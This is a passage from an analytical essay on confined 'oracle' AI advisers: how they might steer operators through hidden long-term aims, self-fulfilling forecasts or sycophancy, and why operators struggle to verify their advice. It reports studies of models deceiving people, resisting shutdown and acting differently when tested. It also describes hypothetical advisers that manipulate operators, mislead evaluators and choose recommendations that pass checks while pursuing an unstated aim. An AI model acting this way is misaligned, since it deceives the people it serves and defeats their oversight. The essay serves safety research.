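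Even a system with kind aims could have reason to steer people. Tegmark's analogy of an adult locked in a cell by five-year-olds still applies if the adult never gets out. Suppose the adult knows that the tinned food will run out by winter and that the children must plant potatoes now. The children may not understand an argument about food they will need months later. To get them to plant, the adult could tell them that digging is a game, praise the most sensible child until the others follow her, and discourage the boy who thinks they should stop visiting the cell. The adult would be steering the children for their own good. The adult would also have good reason to keep them coming back, since they might starve without advice.

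The argument that such a system would steer people requires three things. The system must care about something beyond its answers, and keep caring about it from one question to the next. It must understand roughly how its answers change what people do. And nothing else it cares about can outweigh what it gains by steering them. This third condition is easy to overlook. A doctor could often get a patient to accept treatment by exaggerating the danger, but most doctors don't, because they also care about the patient's right to decide. Influence is useful for most aims, but that doesn't show that every system would seek it whatever it had to give up.

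Such aims could come from training. Bengio points out that AI companies first train their models to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and then train them by trial and error to get results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the second stage can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the developers state a goal that can be interpreted in a way they did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but departs from it afterwards.

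Bengio, Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the best strategy for a reward-maximising system, where feasible, is to seize control of its reward and then protect itself. In the boxed scenario the operators supply the reward, so even a system that aims only to get high marks from them would have a reason to influence them.

Present systems already show some of this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which models deceived people, resisted shutdown while a task was unfinished, or changed their behaviour when they noticed they were being tested. Bengio's essay also discusses incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents coordinated toward goals that nobody had specified. Goal-directed behaviour that nobody asked for is therefore well established. However, these cases mostly involve a single task or test, and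 many of the systems could use software tools. None shows a system keeping one aim through years of separate consultations and pursuing it by choosing among equally good recommendations. That is still conjecture, although it would be very hard to observe.

### Accurate predictions that people act on

A system could also steer people if its developers reward it only for being right. Suppose a government asks a trusted system how likely a bank is to fail this year, and publishes the answer. If the announced risk is below one half, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.30. If the announced risk is one half or more, they rush to withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 0.95. The bank's accounts alone don't determine the risk, because it also depends on the announcement, so the system would be right whether it announced 0.30 or 0.95.

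Now suppose the developers score forecasts by squared error. They count the outcome as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and the loss is the square of the difference between the outcome and the announced probability. For a correct forecast p, the expected loss is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This gives 0.21 for the forecast of 0.30 and 0.0475 for the forecast of 0.95, so the system scores better by making the announcement that ruins the bank. Out of a hundred such banks, about 95 would fail instead of 30.

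The expected loss is lower when the outcome is more certain, whether the bank fails or survives. If calm depositors would reduce the risk to 0.02, the expected loss for the calm announcement would be 0.0196, and the same score would lead the system to save the bank. Changing the formula doesn't help much. The logarithmic score penalises a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. In the original example, the ruinous announcement still has the lower expected loss under this score, at 0.20 compared with 0.61 for the calm one.

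Researchers call a forecast performative if it influences what it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, does something by being spoken. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the same research, finds such effects wherever a model's predictions concern people, and notes that firms whose predictions have enough influence can steer populations toward more profitable outcomes.

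*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast correct if it equals the probabilities that result from announcing it. The question about the bank has two correct forecasts, but some questions have none. If a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, and a forecast of few leads it to relax, neither forecast comes true. Dubarle expected people's reactions to spoil predictions in this way, but in the bank example the depositors' reaction makes the prediction come true.

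Statisticians use proper scoring rules to reward honest forecasts. Under these rules, which include squared error and the logarithmic score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when the forecast does affect the outcome, these rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

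In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) found that proper scoring rules can also reward dishonest forecasts. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes each, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it led to averaged 0.10. For questions with two outcomes, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, though the rule still favours one of the extreme self-fulfilling forecasts over the others. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee that degree of honesty.

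Their own example is also a bank, but with depositors who react smoothly. If a newspaper's AI announces a probability p of a run, the actual probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The honest announcements are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. Under squared error, 0.10 and 0.90 both have an expected loss of 0.09. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the actual probability is 0.946 and the expected loss falls to 0.054, the lowest possible. The AI therefore scores best by making a false announcement, which is also the most damaging one.

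Recommendations create another opportunity to steer people, because people see the results only of the option they choose. Oesterheld and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm (2010) with showing that an expert whose forecasts guide such a choice may gain by giving false ones. Suppose the operators must adopt one of two press schemes and will take whichever has the higher announced chance of success. Scheme A would succeed with probability 0.60 and scheme B with probability 0.05. If the system forecasts honestly, the operators choose A and the system's expected loss is 0.24. If it instead announces 0.04 for A and 0.05 for B, they choose B, which usually fails as predicted, and the system's expected loss is only 0.0475. The operators don't discover that the forecast for A was false because they never try it.

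All of this assumes that the developers compute the reward after the announced forecast has had its effect, and that the system takes this effect into account. A system trained only on old records has had no training on cases where its own forecast changed the outcome. Once people read its forecasts, it might choose them to maximise its score, or it might just report its estimates. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think there is some reason to expect honest reporting, because it is simpler. Both policies have to estimate the probabilities, but maximising the score takes further calculation that does not improve the score during training. A system that only reports its estimates would have no preference between two self-fulfilling forecasts.

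Something would still have to determine which of the two forecasts the system announces. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training in which the developers hold the outcome fixed, adjust the forecast to it, publish the new forecast and repeat. With the two-step depositors, a system that starts at 0.20 moves to 0.30 and stays there, while one that starts at 0.60 moves to 0.95 and stays there. The bank's ruin then results from where the system happened to start, without anyone choosing it or the system seeking it, as in the unintended variant of the scenario.

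The mathematics here is secure, and published forecasts are known to change behaviour. It is conjecture that any present language model chooses forecasts because they are self-fulfilling. In their first stage of training, these models predict existing text, which their predictions cannot change. The problem could arise if a company trained a widely trusted model on the outcomes of the model's own published forecasts, which would seem a natural way to improve its forecasting.

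### Answers that people like

AI companies also train their models on human approval. People, or AI systems trained to predict their ratings, grade the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that were graded highly. Bengio observes that text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true. As a result, models learn to please users at the expense of accuracy, which is called sycophancy.

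Training a system on graders' approval can favour flattery even if the graders value truth. Suppose they approve of welcome answers 90 percent of the time when true and 65 percent when false, and of unwelcome answers 50 percent of the time when true and 20 percent when false. They therefore prefer the true answer when two answers are equally welcome. If the truth is welcome in 70 percent of cases, a system that always tells the truth gets approval 78 percent of the time. A system that always gives the welcome answer, true or not, gets it 82.5 percent of the time, so training favours that system.

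In the newspaper case, a minister who is proud of the vouchers asks whether they are working. The system reports how many papers have survived but leaves out the small publishers that sold their businesses, and the minister extends the scheme. The system leaves them out because it has learned which reports are well received, not because it has a view about ownership of the press. One effect is that the minister misses a chance to correct the policy.

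Rewarding a system for approval makes its answers favor what its operators already like or believe. With millions of users who hold different opinions, some of these effects would cancel out across society, though each user would still be worse informed. The boxed scenario has one small group of operators, whose shared tastes would shape every answer for years. The system needs no foresight, hidden aim or memory to steer people this way, only graders who cannot always tell a true answer from a pleasing one. Telling them apart is hardest when the system knows much more than the graders do.

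A developer could wait and grade the advice by its results, but this would train the system to bring about results through the people it advises. Grading by immediate approval avoids part of this problem, but Bengio and colleagues (2026) point out that it still rewards answers for their effect on the people who evaluate them. If the system is rewarded for approval over a long relationship, it may also gain by making its operators easier to please, much as Oberman's oracle gained from building up reliance.

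Approval is the only one of the three explanations whose whole mechanism researchers have documented in present systems, from training to the behaviour of ordinary products. Flattery alone is unlikely to produce a coherent plan for society, but it could keep a government on a bad course for a long time.

### Does an adviser need goals at all?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could be a tool with no goals of its own. His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route, displays it and lets the driver decide. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. If an adviser can be a tool in this sense, people who worry about its secret aims seem to be confusing the ability to calculate with having goals.

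Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) had already argued against an earlier form of this idea, on the grounds that an AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. Very good answers are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so to find one the system must plan what to find out, choose methods and perhaps improve its own code. People miss this because their own answers feel effortless. Someone who reads the time off a watch doesn't notice wanting anything, though they did a lot on purpose earlier to get the watch and learn to look at it.

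He is right that powerful question-answering takes powerful search, but the search can be limited to finding the answer. A chess program finds one excellent move among a huge number of bad ones, and its search doesn't cover what the opponent does after the game. According to the reading-group notes in *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) allowed that an oracle could be either a tool that isn't like an agent or a rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer. He counted the pocket calculator as a narrow oracle that already surpasses people.

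The two cases are harder to separate once a system directs its own inquiries. Yudkowsky lists acquiring the necessary information among the subgoals of answering well, and a confined system would have to get its operators to supply that information. A system asked about newspapers might answer better if the ministry first tried vouchers in three towns, which would give it a small reason to recommend the trial. How far a system would go in this direction probably depends on whether its developers reward such recommendations. Yudkowsky argued that building an oracle that behaves as people imagine is a large and difficult problem, but he did not claim it was impossible.

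A lack of goals wouldn't make a tool harmless either. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* uses recommended driving routes to show that a predictor can change its environment without manipulation. If enough drivers follow the same map to a quiet street, the traffic moves there. Yudkowsky also asks whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers as its users do, and warn them if they might lose something they value. A tool wouldn't care, so it would have no reason to mention that the vouchers will put small publishers out of business. Removing an adviser's goals therefore addresses the covert variant of the scenario but does little to prevent the unintended one.

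### Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to build a capable adviser without aims is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. It combines a world model, which produces theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by weighing those theories by their probability. Its developers would train it to explain human writing instead of imitating it. Given a text that says somebody fears death, it would treat the statement as something a person wrote and infer the causes. It should then be able to predict how people and other AI systems pursue goals without adopting those goals.

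The 2025 proposal acknowledged an old worry that agency might emerge anyway, and called for more research. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try to address this worry with a training condition called consequence-invariance. Developers may train the system only on a fixed body of data, and may never adjust it, or choose between versions of it, because of what happened after its answers went out. A predictor trained this way is "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. In the bank example, nothing in its training would have favoured 0.95 over 0.30 for the sake of a better score. Separate, auditable code would choose between self-fulfilling forecasts by explicit criteria.

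Under the central theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favoured some over others. The second is the maximum factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if the share were one in a million and training multiplied it by at most a hundred, the chance would be at most one in ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is small because serious harm would take many false assurances of safety that fit together, which random error would hardly ever produce, and that the multiplier is small because nothing in the training rewards harm. They don't measure either number in a working system.

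The argument about the share applies better to a catastrophe that needs many coordinated lies than to the slow changes of the boxed scenario. In the selection model, a bias toward options that are easy to explain was enough to move society without any coordinated lies, and such simple biases are not rare. The result that Bengio and colleagues claim to prove does not cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. Their predictor would give an honest probability that vouchers will concentrate the press, but only if somebody asked.

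The system is still under construction. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers to build it. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio felt desperate about the risks three years earlier but is now convinced that AI without hidden goals is possible. The same article notes that most leading laboratories still prefer autonomous agents, partly because these promise quicker profits.

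### Systems that care only about the current question

A less ambitious hope is that an adviser might have only short-term aims. Researchers call a system myopic if it tries to do well on the current question and gives no weight to later ones. Such a system would have no reason to give a slightly worse answer today to make the ministry more dependent next year. It could still reason about the distant future if somebody asked for a forty-year pension plan, because it can predict later outcomes without having aims about them.

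Myopia would remove most of the first explanation for steering, which depends on long-term aims, but would do much less about the other two. The bank fails or survives within the span of a single question, so a myopic system that maximises its score would still announce 0.95. Rubi and Johannes therefore distinguish myopia from the stronger property of being blind to consequences, which means ignoring every effect of a prediction, including its effect on whether the prediction comes true. A myopic system could also flatter users, since each pleasing answer earns approval immediately.

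It is unclear whether ordinary training produces a myopic system. Consider three systems that have learned to predict accurately. The first is myopic and aims only to get the current prediction right. The second aims to make as many accurate predictions as possible over its lifetime, and would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions. The third aims to make as few errors as possible over its lifetime, and would do best if people stopped asking it anything difficult. As long as their answers don't affect which questions come next, all three do best by predicting as accurately as they can, so their training scores are identical. The differences appear only after people start to act on the answers.

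In the comments on Rubi and Johannes's essay, one reader objects that a system trained on separate questions would obviously be myopic by default. One of the essay's writers replies that this is more likely than not, but that nothing in the training encourages it and nobody can yet guarantee it or test for it. Another reader points out that training a system to win approval can introduce longer-term aims. Training it to imitate human text might too, because the people who wrote the text were often planning years ahead.

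Even a myopic system could take other questions into account if it reasoned in an unusual way. It might treat its own choice as evidence of what identical copies will choose, and give an answer that does slightly worse on the current question because all the copies would do better overall if they answered this way. Rubi and Johannes regard this as a real danger, though nobody knows whether training would produce such reasoning.

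Operators might wipe the system's memory after every question in the hope of making it myopic. This would stop it from keeping notes on a plan, and Bengio and colleagues count the lack of memory between questions as a further protection in their own design. But if training has already given the system a long-term aim, every fresh copy starts with that aim, and it can learn much of what earlier copies achieved from the statistics operators include with the next question.

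## Why can the operators not simply check each recommendation?

An adviser that has hidden aims, or has merely learned to please, would do little harm if the operators could check each recommendation before acting on it. They can check some kinds of answer very well, but others hardly at all.

### From proofs to policies

A mathematical proof is the easiest output to check if it is written in a formal language, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A computer program can then check each step and reject any that is invalid, so the operators don't need to trust the system that wrote the proof.

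A device is harder to check. If the confined system designs a pump, engineers can build fifty and run them until they break. But tests cover only the conditions somebody thought to try, and rare faults take many trials to find. If n pumps run without a failure, the engineers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one pump in 10,000 will burst, they would have to test about 30,000.

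The operators can check a forecast by waiting, but one outcome is weak evidence, since a forecast of 70 percent allows for either result. If events the system rates at 70 percent actually happen 60 percent of the time, the operators would need about 170 such forecasts to have a good chance of noticing. Waiting also fails when the forecast changes the outcome. For example, if the system announces that a bank has a 95 percent risk of failure and the announcement causes the bank to fail, the forecast will appear accurate.

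A social policy is harder to check than any of these. Nobody can prove from axioms that it will work or test it on fifty copies of the country, and waiting shows only what happened with the policy in place. A single memo also usually mixes several kinds of claim. In the newspaper case, the cost per voucher is arithmetic, and the number of households that will use one is a forecast. The government cares about a third kind of claim, that the country will be better off with vouchers. The operators could verify nine tenths of the memo and still know very little about whether that claim is true.

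### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

An AI's work is easiest to check in mathematics, where a computer can verify each step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, written largely by an unreleased model. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.

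OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 more. At least 2.4 percent of the release therefore needed correction, and the true share may be higher because hardly anyone had yet read most of the papers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

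Experts have had trouble reading the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean verification. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages.

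The model used an average of about three hours of computing per result, or some 1,100 hours for all 372. If it spent three hours on each of the roughly 4,000 problems in the evaluation, including those it failed to solve, the total would be 12,000 hours, or less than a year and a half on one such system. An expert who spent two weeks on each of the 719 remaining manuscripts would need more than 27 years. Operators with a fast adviser would likewise receive advice faster than they could check it. They could reduce this imbalance only by asking for less, checking less carefully or having machines do the checking.

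Machine checking works, but people can easily misread what it has verified. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a faulty proof. The theorem states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it produced a proof with the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted it. Somebody who knew only that Lean had accepted "the proof" would conclude that the original argument was sound.

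Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a far more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with a Lean version. One step in the written paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function. The closest Lean result needs five, so the computer verified a weaker claim than the paper's. At another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

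A proof that nobody can follow is confusing, but mathematicians can probably still rely on it. If Lean accepts the proof and the formal statement means what people think it means, the theorem is true. The operators in the newspaper case have no such check. To get one, they would first have to define a healthy press as exactly as mathematicians define a polynomial, and anything they left out of the definition would go unchecked.

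### Four obstacles to checking a policy

The full effects of a policy appear late. The vouchers save newspapers within a year, but the change in ownership takes five. If the operators act on one recommendation a month, they will have acted on sixty more by the time they can fully judge the first. Some of those will depend on the first, just as two of the withdrawn manuscripts depended on a faulty construction. OpenAI could withdraw its three papers in a day, but a ministry that discovers its mistake after five years cannot reverse the sales of small publishers by ending the vouchers.

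Nobody observes the same country without the policy. Researchers usually deal with this by comparing a group that received some treatment with a group that did not. The number of cases they need depends on the effect size d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome within a group. Researchers commonly use a 5 percent significance level, which means accepting a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. They also commonly ask for 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Each group then needs

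n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d² ≈ 16/d²

cases. The 1.96 is how many standard errors a result must be from zero to count as significant. The 0.84 is the extra margin that lets a real effect pass this threshold 80 percent of the time.

Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes 64 cases per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,600, but a national reform supplies only one case. If the government compares its country with a single similar country, the reform must shift the outcome by about four standard deviations for the government to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Using a very large number of comparison countries reduces this only to 2.8 standard deviations, because the effect of the reform is still mixed with whatever else happened to the reformed country that year.

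The government could instead run a trial, with vouchers in fifty towns chosen at random and none in fifty others. This would reliably detect effects of about 0.57 standard deviations or more, which may well be enough to show whether vouchers keep newspapers open. It would probably miss the effect on ownership, because a chain has little reason to buy up small publishers until every household in the country has a voucher. Trials work best for effects that stay within the places where a policy is tried, but many of the changes in the boxed-AI scenario spread through national markets and politics.

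Operators can miss effects on anything they didn't think to measure. They could track 200 indicators, from ownership to voter turnout, but at the 5 percent level about ten would appear to change by chance alone. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by 200. This raises the 16 in the formula to about 40, so detecting an effect of 0.1 requires about 4,000 cases per group. The list would still contain only things that people already have names and statistics for. A new kind of dependence on the adviser, for instance, might not show up in any existing series.

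People also see only the outputs that somebody chose to show them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Unless it does, readers can check every paper in the release and still not know how often the model fails. Similarly, operators can check a recommendation thoroughly and still not know which alternatives the system considered and did not mention.

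Finally, the reasons given for a recommendation may not be the reasons that produced it. In the polynomial example, the user asked for one argument and got another, and both led to the same theorem. In a policy memo, the stated reasons can be even further from the actual ones. The system may write that vouchers are cheap and will save many newspapers. This is true, but it is equally true of the tax credit, so it doesn't explain why the system recommended vouchers. If the operators ask why it chose vouchers over the tax credit, the system can nearly always find some small advantage, such as that households understand vouchers more easily. It could give that answer whether it picked vouchers because they are easy to explain or because they concentrate ownership.

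Operators can check the stated reasons for a recommendation to see whether it is defensible. But the steering adviser in the selection model chooses only among defensible options, so its recommendations would all pass this check. Operators cannot verify a policy as they could a formal proof, so they have to ask whether they trust the adviser, and the memo is poor evidence about that.

### Is checking easier than producing?

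AI risk researchers disagree about how serious these problems are, and part of their disagreement is about checking AI outputs in general. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people cannot inspect an advanced AI's output and determine whether its consequences will be good, because the output takes effect in a real world that they only partly understand. He added that a plan whose effects people could fully work out in advance would have to come from a system weaker than they are in that field. He was thinking mainly of plans powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI.

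Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training language models on human approval, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called Yudkowsky's claim about checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He wrote that in practical research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. His main example was AI systems that contribute to AI safety research, where human researchers could evaluate ideas they could not have thought of themselves.

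John Wentworth, another safety researcher, objected to the general principle that checking is easier than producing in a post titled *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He thinks people take the principle from NP, a class in computer science made up, roughly, of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is no doubt easier than producing in that class, but only because of how computer scientists defined it. As a counterexample from outside NP, he points out that it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

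Christiano and Wentworth can each cite the Navier–Stokes proof as evidence. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and that formalisation and verification took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, so checking took about a fifth as long as producing, as Christiano would expect. Two other findings support Wentworth. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof in late October, some seven weeks after its release. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can always translate mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language, and that the task is in a precise sense harder than deciding whether programs stop.

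Impossibility results of this kind rule out a method that works in every case, but a particular case may still be easy. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot in that study, took three minutes and 24 seconds to find the mismatch between four derivatives and five, once the researchers had pointed it to the right part of the proof. Programmers can also avoid Wentworth's problem by accepting only programs whose loops repeat a fixed number of times, since all of these stop, but they lose some useful programs this way. Operators who accepted only recommendations they could check would likewise lose some useful advice, and perhaps much of it, since they built the system to get advice they could not have worked out themselves.

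Much of the dispute depends on whether the check is meant to show that a proposal does what people want or that it does nothing else. Christiano is right about proofs, most devices, and research ideas that experts can test quickly, where success is what matters and side effects are few. He is also right about part of policy. An experienced official can often see that a scheme will fail, which takes much less work than inventing one that succeeds.

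Wentworth's point applies to complicated documents from a source that the reader doesn't trust. A lawyer can draft a short, safe contract in an afternoon, but may need weeks to be sure that somebody else's 400-page contract contains no trap. Long legislation drafted by the confined system would be similarly hard to check. So would any large program, which is why Tegmark's Omegas decided against selling computer games.

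Yudkowsky is closest to the truth about reforms that change an economy or a political system, and his claim holds even without a superintelligence. Economists still argue about the effects of reforms that ordinary governments carried out decades ago. But because governments have always acted without being able to determine the consequences, the claim is a weaker objection to AI advice in particular. A single, much more capable adviser may also introduce a consistent bias, like the one in the selection model, which operators are unlikely to find by checking recommendations one at a time.

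### When approval replaces checking

Operators who cannot verify a recommendation still have to accept or reject it, and training a system on such judgements can make them less reliable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the standard method of training models on human approval. Evaluators usually had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The two tasks were answering difficult questions about long texts (QuALITY) and solving programming problems (APPS), and the researchers had the correct results for both.

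Nobody had tried to make the models misleading, but after training they were better at convincing people that their answers were right, and no better at either task. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percent on QuALITY and 18.3 percent on APPS.

Suppose, hypothetically, that one recommendation in five is bad, and that the operators accept 90 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones. About 8 percent of the policies they adopt will then be bad. If training the system on their approval leads them to accept 50 percent of the bad recommendations, that share rises to about 12 percent, even though the system makes no more bad recommendations than before.

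The models in that experiment are now old, and their failure to improve at the tasks is weak evidence about current systems, some of which can solve research problems in mathematics. Giving the evaluators more time and expertise might also have helped. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof, and conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. After experts had commented, the company said that at least five attempts were probably correct, but the review had shown that one it had been confident about was wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

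More time helps less when the text itself is hard to understand. Wen and colleagues made judging difficult by limiting it to a few minutes, but specialists could not understand some of the October 2026 manuscripts even with unlimited time. This was a safer kind of failure, because an expert who discards a paper has not been misled by it. A system trained on its readers' approval would learn to write more clearly than those manuscripts, whether or not its conclusions were right.

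The time limit is fairly realistic for politics, since a minister may spend ten minutes on a memo that took a department months. But Wen and colleagues could count false positives because they had an answer key, and nobody has one for a reform of press subsidies. A government whose judgement was getting worse in this way could therefore not notice it by tracking an error rate.

### Chess with an untrustworthy adviser

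Chess lets researchers study advice that the recipient cannot verify, because superhuman advisers already exist and the result of a game is clear. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes giving a player an oracle that is much stronger than either the player or the opponent. The player randomly gets either a friendly oracle, which tries to help the player win, or a deceptive one, which tries to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not which oracle is giving the advice. Obviously bad moves would reveal the deceptive oracle, so it has to suggest moves that look good but turn out badly several moves later.

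The player would choose a move before hearing the oracle, then keep it or switch to a suggested one, which would show whether the advice has any influence. Miller and colleagues would look for the chance of a friendly oracle below which players do best to ignore the advice altogether. They would consider a threshold of 40 percent worse news for oracles in general than one of 20 percent. They would leave out positions that are nearly lost, because a player with little left to lose will follow any advice. A government in the middle of a bank run, when it would most want to consult the confined system, might well do the same.

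The friendly oracle can also struggle to convince the player. The best move in a position can look bizarre to a human, and a deceptive oracle could say anything the friendly one says to defend it. The friendly oracle may therefore have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand. If good players turned out to follow only the advice they understood, that would suggest operators should do the same, though they would lose some of the benefit of a stronger adviser.

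A simpler game in the same paper concerns trust built up over time. A player must open two of many doors. One hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. Before each choice, an oracle that knows what is behind every door suggests one. A friendly oracle can prove it is friendly by pointing to the great prize first, since a deceptive oracle would never let the player have it. Miller and colleagues then add a trap that goes off only if its door is the second one opened, and whose harm far outweighs the value of the great prize. Now a deceptive oracle gains by giving perfect advice in the first round, so a good first answer no longer proves that the oracle is friendly.

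Suppose there are 100 doors, the small prize is worth 1, the trap costs 100, and the player is 90 percent sure at the start that the oracle is friendly. If both kinds of oracle point to the great prize first, finding it leaves the player exactly as sure as before. Following the second suggestion is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100, or −9.1 on average, while picking one of the other 99 doors at random is worth −1. Following the suggestion is better than picking at random only if the player is more than about 98 percent sure that the oracle is friendly. Similarly, operators could learn little from ten years of excellent advice on pumps and batteries about whether to trust the system on a new constitution, if a system with bad aims would have given the same advice.

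Miller and colleagues do not report any games. In 2023, users of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, played a few informal ones with human experts as the advisers. A weaker player received suggestions from several stronger players, some honest and some trying to make the player lose, and had to work out whom to believe. These games show what the advisers' arguments look like, but there were too few to measure how well players cope. Detecting an improvement from winning half of all games to winning three quarters would take about 60 games with advice and 60 without.

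Findings from even a large programme of such tests would apply only partly to social policy. They could show how people weigh suggestions from a source they half trust, and whether they do better by ignoring it. But a chess game ends within hours, and players can repeat it thousands of times under fixed rules. Players can also learn about the oracle from their results, since a deceptive one leads to more losses. An adviser that was steering society would produce good results on everything the government measures, so those results would not reveal the steering.

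Miller and colleagues suggest a variation that comes closer to this. The oracle's only aim would be for the opponent's queen to be captured at some point in the game, and it would neither help nor oppose the player. A player could win regularly with its advice and never suspect that it had an aim of its own. The researchers could count the captured queens afterwards because they chose the oracle's aim, but the operators of a confined system would not know which outcomes to count.

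## Can the advice be made checkable?

Operators cannot verify a social policy by reading a memo about it, so most proposals for making an oracle's advice checkable change the conditions under which it answers. Some limit what the operators ask or how they test the answers, some use other systems to examine the advice, and some change the system's reward so that steering does not increase it.

### Asking only narrow questions

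The simplest way for operators to protect themselves is to avoid certain questions. In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom preferred narrow questions whose answers people can check, understand and reverse, and contrasted asking for a bulldozer design with asking for a redesign of the world economy. Engineers can take a new bulldozer apart, try it on an empty field and scrap it if it works badly. Nobody can test a redesigned economy before adopting it, and nobody understands the present one well enough to say what each part does. If the new economy worked badly, people couldn't go back to the old one, because its firms and contracts would be gone.

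A strict version of the rule would exclude a drug that works for reasons nobody understands, even though researchers can test it in a trial and doctors can stop prescribing it. It would also exclude most advice on pensions, the press or the constitution.

Reversibility is the hardest condition to judge in advance. Repealing the newspaper voucher scheme would not undo the change in ownership, even though parliament could repeal it quickly. It would be more useful to ask what would still be different five years after the government withdrew the measure.

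The rule also applies to only one question at a time. A hundred requests for better bulldozers, cranes and diggers could each pass, yet the resulting machines could together put most of a country's building workers out of a job.

### Auditing a random sample

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then exhaustively checking a random sample of the answers. The operators must draw the sample after the system has answered. If the system could tell which questions they would test, it might answer only those honestly.

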